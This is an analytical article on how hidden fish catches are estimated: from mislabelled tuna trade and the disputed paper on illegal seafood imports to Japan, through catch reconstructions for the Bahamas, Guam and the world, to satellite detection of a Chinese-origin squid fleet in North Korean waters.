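### Vague codes and false labels

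Trade estimates can also miss fish. Six-digit customs codes are the same everywhere, but the longer national codes differ, and some do not separate one kind of bluefin from another. Gagern and colleagues dropped entries that might include other species, which biases their estimate downward. *Impact of stock health on fish prices* uses only the total for all bluefin products in FAO's trade data, because countries did not seem to apply the categories consistently.

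The group also left out Panama and Mexico, whose exports probably came mostly from other bluefin stocks. The campaign group WWF, however, claimed that traders had moved 18,704 tonnes of bluefin (live weight) through Panama between 2000 and 2010, about 1,700 tonnes a year, without anyone reporting it to ICCAT.

Other fish are traded under the wrong species name. In May 2012, 40 tonnes of Atlantic bluefin travelled from Italy to Spain labelled as yellowfin, a cheaper tuna. Such a shipment will be missing from bluefin totals whether the analyst uses the exporting or the importing country's records.

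The best-documented false declarations concern bigeye tuna, and they misstated which ocean the fish came from and which boat caught them. In 2003 Japan reported that its import data showed an implausible amount of Atlantic bigeye from Taiwan and China. Its fisheries agency kept checking the records and found an unrealistically large amount of bigeye that Taiwan's large longliners had supposedly caught in the Indian Ocean. *Information Paper on Import of Atlantic Bigeye Caught By Large-Scale Tuna Longline* (2004), which Japan submitted to the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, also reports that Japan's coast guard seized the *Lung Yuin* on 6 July 2004. The freezer ship flew Panama's flag and belonged to a Taiwanese operator's fleet.

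Catch limits apply ocean by ocean, so a longliner that has used up its Atlantic quota can transfer its tuna to a cargo ship, and the papers can then give the Indian Ocean as the place of capture or name a different longliner. In a paper to the preparatory conference of the WCPFC, the RFMO for tuna in the western and central Pacific, Japan concluded that owners of Taiwanese longliners and cargo ships did this "widely and systematically". Japan estimated the disguised bigeye at around 18,000 tonnes in the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, and thought the amounts were much smaller in the western Pacific.

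In its reply to the WCPFC conference, Taiwan accepted that the *Lung Yuin* case was alarming and that transport ships had acted as intermediaries in laundering. It objected to Japan's use of individual cases and indirect evidence to suggest extensive laundering in the Pacific. That is a fair objection to the Pacific claim, which even Japan presented cautiously. Japan also had an interest in the matter because its longliners competed with Taiwan's. It made these accusations a year before it agreed to a review of its own tuna market.

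ICCAT nevertheless sided with Japan. In 2004 it formally identified Taiwan, which it calls Chinese Taipei, under its rules on trade measures. The reason, according to the next year's recommendation, ICCAT (2005), was "excessive catches and laundering activities in bigeye tuna fisheries". According to Lee (2007), in *On the conservation and management of Highly Migratory Species*, the commission cut Taiwan's Atlantic bigeye quota from 14,900 tonnes to 4,900. Japan's figure of 18,000 tonnes exceeds both quotas, though it may cover more than one year and two oceans. Chen (2012) blames Taiwan's failure since the 1990s to deal with illegal fishing, laundering and an oversized fleet.

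Falsifying the ocean where fish were caught does not change the world total, so an analyst who adds up all bigeye imports will still count the fish. But anyone comparing imports with catches for each ocean will find the gap in the wrong ocean. In this case, the documents helped to expose the fraud because they stated the ocean and the fleet, which let Japanese officials ask whether those boats could plausibly have caught so much there.

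### The dispute over Japan's illegal imports

Pramod, Pitcher and Mantha (2017), in *Estimates of illegal and unreported seafood imports to Japan*, concluded that 24% to 36% of the 2.15 million tonnes of wild seafood that Japan imported in 2015 was illegal or unreported, or roughly 520,000 to 770,000 tonnes. Ocean Outcomes' press release about the paper, *New Study Reveals High Risk of Illegal Seafood Imports Entering Japanese Market*, valued these imports at $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion and said that the study covered 27 products from nine countries.

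Clarke and Gagern compared trade with reported catches or quotas. Pramod and colleagues instead estimated what share of each product was illegal and multiplied that share by the imports. Customs data show how much was imported but cannot be used to check the illegal share, so the accuracy of the result depends on the sources for those shares.

The paper estimated that 15% to 22% of Alaska's pollock exports to Japan were illegal and unreported, as were 10% to 20% of its salmon exports and 10% to 18% of its crab exports. Chris Oliver, head of the US National Marine Fisheries Service, wrote to the editor of *Marine Policy* on 11 October 2017. Oliver (2017), in *NMFS defends Alaska management after IUU claims*, called these fisheries "among the best managed and closely monitored in the world". He demanded that the journal retract the paper unless the researchers disclosed much more about their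 data and methods.

Oliver had a personal stake. Retraction Watch's *Senior NOAA appointee calls for retraction of paper on illegal fishing* (2017) pointed out that he had spent 16 years running the council that manages Alaska's fisheries. Companies that process pollock at sea also objected. The editor replied only that he normally expected such debates to take place in the journal.

The more damaging criticism came from a group of scientists who knew the fisheries. Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Retraction drama continues* reports that they found no rate of illegal fishing in any of the paper's references. They also noted that the paper counted illegal discards and unreported recreational catch among its sources. Fish discarded at sea off Alaska do not reach Japan, so this objection holds regardless of Oliver's motives.

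The journal took more than a year to decide. On 1 November, Fiorillo (2018) complained in *A Retraction is Not Enough*, an editorial for the trade publication IntraFish, that the paper still stood. In Saving Seafood's copy of the editorial, Tony Pitcher, one of the three researchers, said that he had a corrected table with only 2% illegal catch from the US pollock fishery, that it had been waiting for almost a year, and that the editor wanted a retraction and a new submission instead of a correction.

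IntraFish reported that the journal retracted the paper just before Christmas, at the editor's request according to Pitcher, and that the researchers submitted a revised version in February 2019. The journal published the revised version, which kept the estimate of 15% to 22% for pollock but attributed only 2% to illegal fishing in the United States. Based on the accounts of two confidential informants, it attributed the rest to foreign fish mixed in after the pollock left Alaska.

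Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist at the University of Washington, then led a published rebuttal with a title describing the methods as "not credible". Oliver also signed it. Hilborn asked how the estimate could stay exactly the same when the explanation for it had changed completely. He also pointed out that the original paper had not mentioned mixing, and that readers could not judge the informants without knowing what they had said.

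Mixing is plausible, since much of the world's fish is processed in third countries. But that is no evidence for 15% to 22% in particular, and I find Hilborn's question hard to answer in the researchers' favour. Sustainable Fisheries UW, a website from Hilborn's university, goes further and infers from the publisher's retraction policy that the journal had judged the original estimates fraudulent. That does not follow, because journals also retract papers for honest mistakes. The first paper was retracted, and the second is in print alongside a rebuttal.

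## Reconstructing a country's whole catch

Trade and market records only show fish that somebody sells. They miss fish that families catch and eat themselves, fish that tourists catch with a rod, and unwanted fish that trawler crews throw overboard. Catch reconstruction tries to include these fish too, fishery by fishery, using whatever evidence is available.

Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist at the University of British Columbia, proposed the method in a short paper in 1998. He recalled in his foreword to Zeller and Pauly's *Reconstruction of marine fisheries catches for key countries and regions (1950-2005)* (2007) that he had expected to need it only for places UN statistics covered badly, such as the Caribbean. By 2016 his research group, the Sea Around Us project, had applied it to the waters of every coastal country.

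### From the official figures to a full series

The method addresses the way catch statistics treat missing data. If a government has no data on a fishery, the statistician leaves a blank, which later users count as zero when they add up the column. Pauly and Zeller (2016), in *Catch reconstructions reveal that global marine fisheries catches are higher than reported*, argue that zero is a bad estimate for a fishery known to exist. Fishing throws a "shadow" on the society around it, in the fish people eat, the fuel boats burn and the number of boats on the beach, so a cautious analyst can always make a better estimate than zero.

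To reconstruct a country's catch, the analyst has to:

1. Take the official series, usually the one the government sends to FAO, and compare it with the national records behind it.
2. List what the series leaves out. A species that people certainly catch but that never appears in the statistics is a good clue, such as the cockles that women gather in an estuary.
3. Look for other evidence on the missing fisheries, including household surveys, nutrition studies, colonial archives and local experts.
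4. Turn this evidence into anchor points. An anchor point is an estimate for one kind of fishing in one year, which the analyst scales up from the place studied to the whole country by population, number of fishers or area of fishing ground.
5. Fill in the years between anchor points.
6. Add the results to the official series.
7. Score how reliable the data are for each kind of fishing in each of three periods, from 1 (very low, which means an error of ±50%) to 4 (very high, ±10%).

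Step 5 supplies most of the yearly numbers. For commercial fishing, the analyst usually draws a straight line between two anchor points. For fishing whose catch isn't sold, the analyst interpolates the catch per person and multiplies it by each year's population. Both methods assume that people kept fishing in the years without data, which is reasonable because fishing is hard to stop. The project makes exceptions for hurricanes and wars.

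Step 4 has its own bias, because researchers tend to study places where the fishing is good. Pauly and Zeller say they therefore scale up conservatively.

The project divides fishing into four sectors. Industrial fishers use large boats that need a lot of capital. Artisanal fishers use small boats but sell most of their catch. Subsistence fishers mostly eat their catch, and recreational fishers fish for enjoyment. The project lists discards separately, and most of them come from industrial boats.

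### The Bahamas from 1950 to 2010

The Bahamas is a convenient example because its unreported catch is easy to see. In 2010 the country had 347,000 residents and more than 5 million visitors, many of whom came partly to fish and eat fish. *Unreported catch and tourist demand on local fisheries of small island states* (Smith and Zeller, 2015) reconstructs 61 years of the country's catch.

The official series covers only commercial landings, and not all of those. Inspectors visit some of the places where boats land fish, and the government does not scale up their figures to cover the rest. Nobody knew how many landing places there were, so Smith and Zeller asked fisheries department staff what fraction of each kind of fish was likely to be missing, and raised the figures for 1970 to 2010 accordingly.

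The official data were worse for the colonial years. FAO gives a total catch of 600 tonnes for 1950, but according to a colonial report, the islands exported 1,381 tonnes of spiny lobster alone that year. Smith and Zeller multiplied the average commercial catch per resident in 1970–1975 by the population of each earlier year. For 1950 this gives 1,221 tonnes, twice the official figure but still less than the lobster exports. They call the estimate conservative, but it is probably just too low, and the export record would have been a better basis for that year.

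Subsistence fishing had no written records, so the anchor points came from the same department's staff. They thought that before 1970, 40% of residents in the less developed "Family Islands" ate the equivalent of two plate-sized snappers a week from their own fishing, or 32.55 kg a year. On the two more developed islands, they thought 10% ate the equivalent of one a week, or 16.29 kg a year. The estimated shares fell steadily through the 1970s to 20% and 5% in 1980, and stayed there.

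To see how the calculation runs for 2010, suppose that 50,000 of the 347,000 residents lived in the Family Islands:

- 50,000 × 20% × 32.55 kg = 326 tonnes
- 297,000 × 5% × 16.29 kg = 242 tonnes

The total is about 570 tonnes, which is close to the published result. Pew Charitable Trusts (2015), which funded the project at the time, gives 33,000 tonnes of subsistence catch for the whole period, or about 540 tonnes a year.

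The whole reconstructed catch is 2.6 times FAO's figure, which implies an official total of about 340,000 tonnes.

| Sector | Reconstructed catch, 1950–2010 (t) | In the official figures (t) | Missing (t) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 361,000 | about 340,000 | about 21,000 | 4% |
| Subsistence | 33,000 | 0 | 33,000 | 6% |
| Recreational | 490,000 | 0 | 490,000 | 90% |
| Total | 884,000 | about 340,000 | about 544,000 | 100% |

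(The last three columns are arithmetic from the totals and the ratio of 2.6.)

This whole gap could exist without anyone concealing their catch, because the government never asked sport fishers what they caught. Reading the ratio of 2.6 as a measure of cheating would be almost entirely wrong.

The result depends on the recreational estimate, which averages about 8,000 tonnes a year. If overnight visitors had caught all of it, that would be nearly 6 kg per visitor, including those who didn't fish, even at the 2010 level of 1.37 million visitors. Earlier years had far fewer visitors. Residents caught some of the fish, but the estimate is high enough to justify an independent survey of anglers.

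Smith scored the data herself, because she knew the sources best. In the list that accompanies the global study, the scores for recreational data rise from 1 in 1950–1969 to 3 in 1990–2010, while those for subsistence data stay at 1 throughout. Smith and Zeller take a score of 1 to mean that the true catch could be 50% lower or 90% higher than estimated. If the recreational estimate were twice the true catch in every year, the total would still be about 1.9 times the official figure. It is therefore fairly certain that a large gap exists, but its size is much less certain.

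### An anchor that nobody measured

Guam, a US island territory in the western Pacific, is a harder test because surveyors there have counted catches since the mid-1960s by interviewing fishers at marinas and along the shore. Zeller, Booth and colleagues (2007), in *Re-estimation of small-scale fishery catches for U.S. flag-associated island areas*, considered Guam's figures the most reliable of the three territories they studied. But they wanted a series starting in 1950, before the surveys began.

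They calculated the 1950 catch from food. They assumed that each person ate as much reef and bottom fish as in 1980, 26.6 kg a year, and that imports per person were half the 1980 level, 10.6 kg. For a population of about 60,000:

- Fish eaten: 1,594 tonnes
- Fish imported: 637 tonnes
- Fish caught locally: 957 tonnes

The local catch in 2002 was about 129 tonnes, estimated from imports and surveys. Zeller and colleagues report an 86% decline for Guam, from 957 tonnes to 129.

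Both inputs for 1950 are assumptions, and the size of the decline depends on them. If imports per person had already been at the 1980 level, the 1950 catch would have been about 320 tonnes and the decline 60%. If people had eaten only 20 kg of fish each, the catch would have been about 560 tonnes and the decline 77%.

For 1980, the same food calculation, fish eaten minus fish imported, gives a catch of 517 tonnes, while surveys from around that time give roughly 140. Zeller and colleagues say that the early boat surveys missed at least half of the catch, and the shore surveys for 1980 and 1981 were sparse. Even so, two methods that should agree differ by a factor of more than three, and the 1950 figure relies on the method that gives the higher estimate.

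Guam's catch still probably fell, since observers were already worried about overfishing there in 1970. The study found that the combined catch of the three territories fell 77% between 1950 and 2002, while the official figures rose. The finding that catches fell is more credible than the exact figure of 77%.

### The world total

Pauly and Zeller estimated the world's catch by adding together three layers. The largest consists of 247 reconstructions of what countries caught in their own waters. Several hundred researchers produced these, using an average of about 35 publications for each. The second layer is what boats caught in other countries' waters, and the third is the catch of tuna and other large ocean fish that the RFMOs record.

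| | 1950 | 1996 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to FAO (million t) | 18.0 | 85.6 | 76.9 |
| Reconstructed (million t) | 30.9 | 130.4 | 109.0 |
| Published range (million t) | 14.3–47.5 | 69.1–191.7 | 54.9–163.1 |
| Gap (million t) | 12.9 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gap as a share of the reported catch | 72% | 52% | 42% |

Both series peak in 1996, at about 130 million tonnes in the reconstruction and 86 million in the official figures. The gap that year was larger than the entire annual reported catch in the mid-1960s.

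The published range is hard to interpret. Its lower end is below the reported catch, although the reconstruction starts from the reported catch and, outside a few countries, only adds to it. The range for 1950 is ±54%, wider than the ±50% given to the worst data in the scoring table, so it cannot be a simple average of the scores. If errors in different countries were unrelated, they would partly cancel and the true range would be narrower, but not if analysts everywhere made the same kind of mistake, such as overestimating how much local fish people ate in the past.

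Pauly and Zeller reply that the range is secondary. They want to remove a known bias, the omission of some sectors, whereas statistical ranges describe how much repeated estimates would scatter. They add that official figures also rest on samples and multipliers, and that governments publish them with no range. The comparison is fair, but it does not make the 130 million figure more exact, and a careful reader would take it to mean "well above 86 million".

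### What the missing fish consist of

Pauly and Zeller published the reconstructed catch of each sector but not how much of each sector governments had reported. Some of the split follows from what FAO's figures exclude. FAO's database leaves out discards altogether, national figures rarely include subsistence catches, and they largely omit recreational ones. If the official 85.6 million tonnes for 1996 consisted only of fish that industrial and artisanal boats landed, the gap divides like this:

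| Part of the catch | Reconstructed, 1996 (million t) | Missing (million t) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discards | 14.7 | 14.7 | 33% |
| Subsistence | 4.1 | 4.1 | 9% |
| Recreational | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2% |
| Industrial and artisanal landings | 110.9 | 25.3 | 56% |

The 2010 split is almost the same, with discards at 30% and commercial landings again at 56%. For countries that reported some subsistence catch, the subsistence row is slightly too large and the commercial row slightly too small.

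So up to 44% of the gap in 1996 came from fish that the official statistics were never designed to count, or that few countries had tried to count. In a Mongabay interview, *New atlas bolsters global perspective of fisheries* (2016), Pauly explained that countries built their statistics to tax the fish that people sold, and discarded fish brought in no tax. FAO asks governments not to report discards in these figures, so their absence is not a sign of evasion.

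The other 25 million tonnes are unreported commercial landings, which include both honest and dishonest omissions. Some come from small boats at beaches that no inspector visits, as in the Bahamas, and some from fleets hiding catch above their quota. The reconstruction does not separate the two. It defines illegal fishing narrowly, as foreign boats fishing in a country's waters without permission, and even then the project usually cannot tell legal boats from illegal ones because many access agreements are secret or informal. For about two dozen countries, mostly in West Africa, the project could estimate the illegal catch by multiplying an estimated number of illegal boats by a typical catch. The 130 million tonnes therefore does not give a worldwide figure for illegal fishing.

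### How fast the catch is falling

Pauly and Zeller's claim about the trend drew the most criticism. They found that the reconstructed catch fell by 1.22 million tonnes a year after 1996, more than three times as fast as the official catch, which fell by 0.38 million tonnes a year. FAO had described the official trend as stable.

FAO published a critical response the day the paper appeared, and Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Do “Catch Reconstructions” really Implicate Overfishing?* collected comments from five scientists. One of them, Karl-Michael Werner of the University of Bergen, argued that 1996 was a temporary high and 2010 a temporary low, so comparing them exaggerates the decline. He also pointed out that discards had fallen by about 5 million tonnes, which is good news.

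Both objections can be checked against the published yearly totals. The table shows the slope of a straight line fitted to all the years, in million tonnes a year.

| Series | 1996–2010 | 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to FAO | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Reconstructed | −1.22 | −1.02 |
| Reconstructed, without discards | −0.85 | −0.72 |

Starting the trend lines in 1998, when catches dipped sharply, flattens all of them but leaves the reconstructed line much steeper than the official one, so the choice of years does not explain the difference. Discards matter more, because FAO's series has never included them. The like-for-like comparison is with the bottom row, which leaves them out. It shows catches declining after 1996 a little over twice as fast as in the official figures. Falling discards account for about 44% of the headline difference.

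Werner also said that two large fisheries, Peruvian anchoveta and Alaska pollock, account for about 10 million tonnes of the decline, which weakens any claim about the world's fish in general. But if governments recorded these two industrial fisheries reasonably well, they cannot explain why the reconstruction fell more than the official figures, because the same drop appears in both. The official figures fell by only 8.7 million tonnes in total, so their catches from all other fisheries must have risen slightly. In the reconstruction, those catches fell by about 11 million tonnes, including discards.

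Pauly and Zeller's explanation is that countries keep improving their statistics without correcting the figures for earlier years, which they call "presentist bias". Suppose a country's industrial catch falls from 100 to 80 tonnes while its small boats catch a steady 30 tonnes, and the government starts counting small boats halfway through. The reported catch rises from 100 to 110 tonnes, although the real catch has fallen from 130 to 110.

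*The 'presentist bias' in time-series data* (2018) gives Mozambique and Tanzania as examples of the bias. According to an account of the work on Saving Seafood, Mozambique's reported small-scale catch rose by 800% from 2003 to 2004, when a new reporting scheme began to include fishers who had been there all along. Guam's neighbours illustrate the other half of the mechanism, incomplete earlier records, because their official figures had covered mainly commercial catches.

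The argument for presentist bias is strong. A ninefold increase in a single year has no other plausible cause, and FAO's totals can only be as consistent as the national figures they are built from. But the argument can't establish how much of the flat official trend comes from this bias, because that depends on the reconstructed past catches, which have the weakest anchors.

Martin Pastoors, chief science officer of a trawler owners' association, gave the Netherlands as an example of how a reconstructed past can be wrong. He wrote that the researchers took a category that scientists' working groups call "unallocated" catch and treated it as unreported, though much of it came only from different ways of converting dead weight to live weight. They then extended the numbers back to 1950, across about forty years that had no such data. Pastoors represents the boats in question, but anyone with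 the working-group reports can check his claim. If he is right, a conversion error created a false gap in the Dutch reconstruction, and step 5 spread it over most of the series.

David Agnew of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries as sustainable, found a similar problem in the Antarctic, an area he knew well. The reconstruction seemed to include about 100,000 tonnes of unreported catch there, apparently krill, that he could not trace to any evidence. He still suspected that the broad conclusions were correct.

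Ray Hilborn, the University of Washington scientist who later disputed the estimates of Japan's illegal imports, thought these reconstructions unreliable. He wrote that scientists can spend months working out the historical catch of a single American stock and still not trust the result, whereas one person might reconstruct the catch of all a country's fisheries in a few months. The Bahamas figures partly support him, since much of the work there consisted of asking one department's staff. But his argument applies equally to the official figures, because a government that never surveyed its anglers has put even less work into the zero it reports for their catch.

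Hilborn's stronger objection was to Pauly's claim in the press that overfishing had caused the decline. Hilborn replied that catches are a poor guide to how many fish are left. Catches in the Mediterranean had held up although many stocks there were badly overfished, while catches in the northeast Pacific had fallen although the fish were plentiful. Catches can also fall because managers have cut a quota to let a stock recover.

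Pauly and Zeller had anticipated this. When they removed the United States, Australia, New Zealand and western Europe, where quotas are common, the rest of the world's catch still fell by 1.01 million tonnes a year. The test supports their argument but is incomplete, because it leaves in the falling discards and the catch of Peru, which also sets quotas and has one of the world's largest fisheries. Overfishing plausibly caused part of the decline, but the catch figures alone are not enough to determine how much.

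FAO staff continued the argument in the journal *Marine Policy*, defending FAO's statistics as "the best they can possibly be". Pauly and Zeller (2017) replied in *The best catch data that can possibly be?* that FAO's figures, like all data, are estimates that evidence can refute. They have the better case on this point, because FAO depends on what governments send and can do a careful job and still publish a poor number. They also said they had no wish to replace FAO's work, and asked for corrections to past years' figures.

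The Maritime Executive's *Global fisheries catch declining despite statistics* compares a reconstructed catch of about 110 million tonnes in recent years with FAO's "around 91 million". But the marine catches reported to FAO did not exceed 86 million tonnes in any year from 1950 to 2010, so the 91 million probably includes fish from lakes and rivers, which the reconstruction leaves out. If so, the gap in marine catches is wider than the article suggests.

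### China at home and abroad

The gap can also be negative, when a government reports more fish than its boats caught. Watson and Pauly (2001), in *Systematic Distortions in World Fisheries Catch Trends*, argued that China had over-reported enough to distort the world total. Their statistical model predicted the catch in each part of the ocean from conditions such as depth and plankton growth. The predictions were close to the reported catches for most of the world, but in the waters around China the reported catch was about 10 million tonnes in 1999, against a predicted 5.5 million.

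With China's figures corrected, the world catch had been falling since the late 1980s, while the official total was still rising. According to the abstract, large swings in the Peruvian anchoveta catch also help create false trends.

Watson and Pauly's model is indirect evidence, because a sea can be more productive than others with similar depth and plankton, or people can fish it harder. Governments that set growth targets have a reason to report growth, and official figures from Southeast Asia give the model some support. Pauly and Zeller point to Myanmar and Vietnam, whose reported catches rose by 121% and 47% in a decade, growth that FAO called "astonishing". Indonesia's official catch in its western waters barely changed after it banned trawling there in 1980.

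*China's distant-water fisheries in the 21st century* (Pauly et al., 2014) collected reports of Chinese fishing vessels around the world, estimated how many worked in each country's waters, and multiplied those numbers by a typical yearly catch for each type of boat. The result was about 4.6 million tonnes a year for 2000 to 2011, roughly twelve times what China reported to the FAO for these fleets.

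Both factors in the multiplication are uncertain. The vessel counts came from scattered reports, which satellite tracking can now supplement, and a boat seen once may not have fished all year. Some Chinese-owned boats may also fly the host country's flag or work under charter, so that the host reports their catch. Those fish would be missing from China's figures but not from the world's. A twelvefold gap is large enough that some of it would remain even if these errors were considerable, but the 4.6 million is a rough estimate.

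The two Chinese errors nearly cancel:

| Waters | Estimated catch (million t) | Reported (million t) | Gap (million t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's own, 1999 | 5.5 | 10.1 | −4.6 |
| Distant, yearly average 2000–2011 | 4.6 | about 0.4 | about +4.2 |
| Sum | 10.1 | about 10.5 | about −0.4 |

The periods differ, so the sum is only illustrative. But comparing China's reported total catch with an independent estimate would show almost nothing wrong, because the errors in the two parts, each more than 4 million tonnes, would nearly cancel. Scientists would still think that the East China Sea yields twice as much fish as it does, and the countries whose waters the distant fleet works in, of which there were more than 90 in the 2000s, would underestimate how much fish is taken from them.

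## Estimating catch from satellite tracking of vessels

Reconstruction needs somebody ashore who knows roughly what people catch. For fleets that work far from home or in closed waters there may be nobody to ask, but satellites can still detect the boats. An analyst can then work out how much fishing the boats did and multiply it by the catch rate of a similar fleet whose catch is known:

Catch = vessel-days × catch per vessel-day

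A vessel-day is one vessel fishing for one day. Pauly's group did a similar multiplication for China's distant-water fleet, but took its boat counts from scattered reports. Satellites have greatly improved the count of vessel-days, while the catch rate still comes from catch records.

### What each sensor detects

The easiest boats to follow are those that report their own position. Ships do this by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. According to *Seasonal variability in global industrial fishing effort*, they send a signal every 2 seconds to 3 minutes, and almost all fishing vessels above 300 gross tons (a measure of ship size, not cargo weight) must carry an AIS device. Shore stations and satellites pick up the signals, which include a nine-digit number identifying the vessel and its flag.

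Governments also run vessel monitoring systems (VMS), through which licensed fishing boats send their positions to the authorities, but outsiders can rarely get the data. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* classes AIS and VMS as "cooperative" because they depend on the vessel reporting itself. Like the logbook, they therefore rely on the crew's honesty, and a crew that wants to hide can switch off the transponder or send a false position.

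Radar satellites can detect vessels without the crew's cooperation, at night and through cloud, by sending out microwaves and recording the echoes. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, detected more than 70% of vessels 25 metres long and more than 90% of those at least 50 metres long in images from Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites. But each satellite returns to the same place only every 12 days, and a vessel appears in its images as a bright spot that gives an approximate length but no name.

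| Source | What it gives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity, position and course, almost continuously | Boats that carry no device, switch it off or send false data, and coastal waters with poor satellite reception |
| VMS | Positions of licensed boats, for the government | Unlicensed boats, and usually everything as far as outsiders are concerned |
| Radar | Large metal vessels and their approximate length, in any weather | Names, many small or wooden boats, and whatever happens between passes |
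| Night-light images | Boats that fish with bright lamps | Boats that work without lamps, and cloudy nights |
| High-resolution optical images | The shape and type of a vessel | Night, cloud, and any area that nobody photographed |

### How software recognises fishing

A boat's course and speed give good clues, though not proof, about whether it was fishing. A cargo ship holds a straight course at a steady speed, while a trawler goes slowly back and forth over the same ground. A longliner spends hours laying its line and then returns along it, more slowly, to haul in the fish.

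Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes maps of fishing activity, uses two neural networks (programs that learn patterns from labelled examples) to find these clues in AIS data. David Kroodsma, its research director, and his colleagues published the method in 2018. One network identifies the type of vessel and its gear, with 95% accuracy according to *Seasonal variability in global industrial fishing effort*. The other identifies when the vessel was fishing. Adding up those periods gives the fishing effort for each type of gear. If the software gets the gear wrong, the analyst will multiply the effort by the wrong catch rate.

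Radar images are harder to interpret, because even an expert often can't tell whether a bright spot is a fishing boat. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a set of 991 large radar images for training software to identify fishing boats, takes some of its labels from matching the spots with AIS signals. Human analysts also checked the images, so that the software learns from boats that don't broadcast too. The most reliable labels still come from broadcasting vessels, and software that learns mainly from them may do worse on fleets that look different.

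### The squid fleet in North Korean waters

Since 2003, reported catches of Pacific flying squid have fallen by 80% in South Korean waters and 82% in Japanese waters. Jungsam Lee of the Korea Maritime Institute suspected that the many Chinese boats heading north each season, apparently to fish off North Korea, were partly responsible. In 2017 the UN Security Council barred North Korea from selling fishing rights, as part of its sanctions over missile tests. Lee expected the squid to benefit, but the 2017 catch was another record low.

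In early 2018 he took the problem to Jaeyoon Park, a data scientist at Global Fishing Watch. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Illuminating dark fishing in North Korea*, the organisation's public map showed little sign of industrial fishing in those waters, and the team suspected that the boats were "dark", meaning that they did not broadcast their position.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined four kinds of satellite data to find them. Two of the co-authors, Hanich and Seto, described the work in an article for The Conversation, and Park gave a short account in *No longer a secret* (2021). The team worked roughly as follows:

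1. They trained a neural network to find pair trawlers in high-resolution daylight images. Pair trawlers drag one large net between two boats, so they show up as a pair.
2. They compared the number and location of the trawlers with radar images, which also cover cloudy days.
3. They looked for lighting vessels, which lure squid to the surface with lamps, in night-time images. Chinese lighting vessels carry as many as 700 bulbs, while the North Korean boats are 10 to 20 metres long and use 5 to 20, so brightness separates the two fleets.
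4. They added AIS tracks from the boats that did broadcast, which showed the ports they left and returned to.

| Vessels of Chinese origin | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair trawlers | 796 | 588 |
| Lighting vessels | 108 | 130 |
| Total | 904 | 718 |

Only a fraction of the boats broadcast AIS, so the tracks alone would show only that some of the fleet came from China. But the South Korean coast guard had also identified hundreds of boats of Chinese origin passing through its waters on their way north, and observers had seen the same vessels working in Chinese waters. Together, this is strong evidence that the fleet came from China, but it does not show who sent it. In *Report Exposes Rampant Illegal Fishing in North Korean Waters*, Global Fishing Watch assumes that Chinese interests own the boats but thinks they are probably "three-no boats", which have no registration, no flag and no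 licence.

Global Fishing Watch had its own reason to want a striking result. In its *Experts from four countries joined forces to find out the real cause*, Park writes that the organization had been looking for a real case to test its machine learning on. The coast guard's sightings are valuable partly because they don't depend on that software.

The UN sanctions panel's 2019 and 2020 reports put the fleet much lower, at about 200 Chinese vessels. That count came from unnamed member states, which offered little evidence for it. Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020) reports that radar images showed more than 600 pair trawlers in North Korean waters on a single day, 28 May 2020. For the panel's count to be right, the software would have had to mistake hundreds of other ships for trawlers.

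### From vessel counts to tonnes of squid

Park and colleagues estimated that the fleet caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid in 2017 and 2018, worth more than $440 million. They multiplied the number of vessels operating over the season by a catch per unit effort for each type of vessel. These catch rates came from smaller South Korean boats that fished nearby.

Satellites do not photograph the whole sea every day, so an analyst has to estimate the number of boats on the days between images. If images show 400 boats on 1 June and 500 on 11 June, and the number rose steadily, there were 450 boats on average over the ten days, or 4,500 vessel-days.

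The published totals are enough to work back to a rough catch rate, with one figure borrowed from the 2019 season. Global Fishing Watch counted at least 790 vessels that year and about 82,000 vessel-days, or 104 days for each boat. If the boats fished as many days in 2017 and 2018:

- 904 + 718 = 1,622 vessel-seasons
- 1,622 × 104 = about 169,000 vessel-days
- 164,000 ÷ 169,000 = 0.97 tonnes of squid per vessel-day

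The 2019 figures imply a similar rate, 0.9 to 1.1 tonnes per vessel-day. Global Fishing Watch valued that year's catch at about $240 million, which is about 75,000 tonnes at its implied price for 2020 ($3,200 a tonne) or 90,000 tonnes at its implied price for 2017–2018 ($2,700). The 2019 analysis used the same method, so the agreement is not an independent check. The rate is also approximate, because the vessel-days seem to come from the coast guard's counts and the catch from satellite detections.

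The table changes one input at a time. The alternatives are illustrative, not measured.

| Change | Squid catch, 2017–2018 (t) |
|---|---|
| None (1,622 vessels × 104 days × 0.97 t) | 164,000 |
| Each boat fished 80 days a season instead of 104 | 126,000 |
| Cloud hid a tenth of the vessel-days | 182,000 |
| A quarter of the pair trawlers were after other species | 129,000 |
| The catch rate was a third lower | 109,000 |
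| The catch rate was twice as high | 328,000 |

Park calls the estimate conservative, because cloud and gaps in coverage hid some vessels and larger boats should catch more than the South Korean ones. Both points are reasonable. If trawlers and lighting vessels caught similar amounts, 0.97 tonnes per vessel means each pair of trawlers caught about two tonnes a day in its shared net, which seems modest for industrial trawlers.

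Other errors could make the estimate too high. A fleet of 900 boats may crowd its fishing grounds, lowering each boat's catch. Some boats will have been sheltering from storms or waiting on days when the analysis counted them as fishing. Squid may also have been scarcer or more plentiful north of the boundary, and no sensor can show which. If South Korean skippers report less than they catch, a rate based on their reports will be too low.

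Based on the satellite data, a large fleet was almost certainly taking many tens of thousands of tonnes of squid. The claim that it caught about as much as Japan and South Korea combined is less certain, because it would not hold if the catch rate were one-third lower. The claim also depends on the two countries' reported catches, which may contain errors too.

China has provided no data on this fleet, so there is no reported catch to subtract from the estimate. The unreported catch equals the whole estimate only if China left all the squid out of its statistics, and officials may have counted some of it as catch from Chinese waters.

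### The decline in 2020

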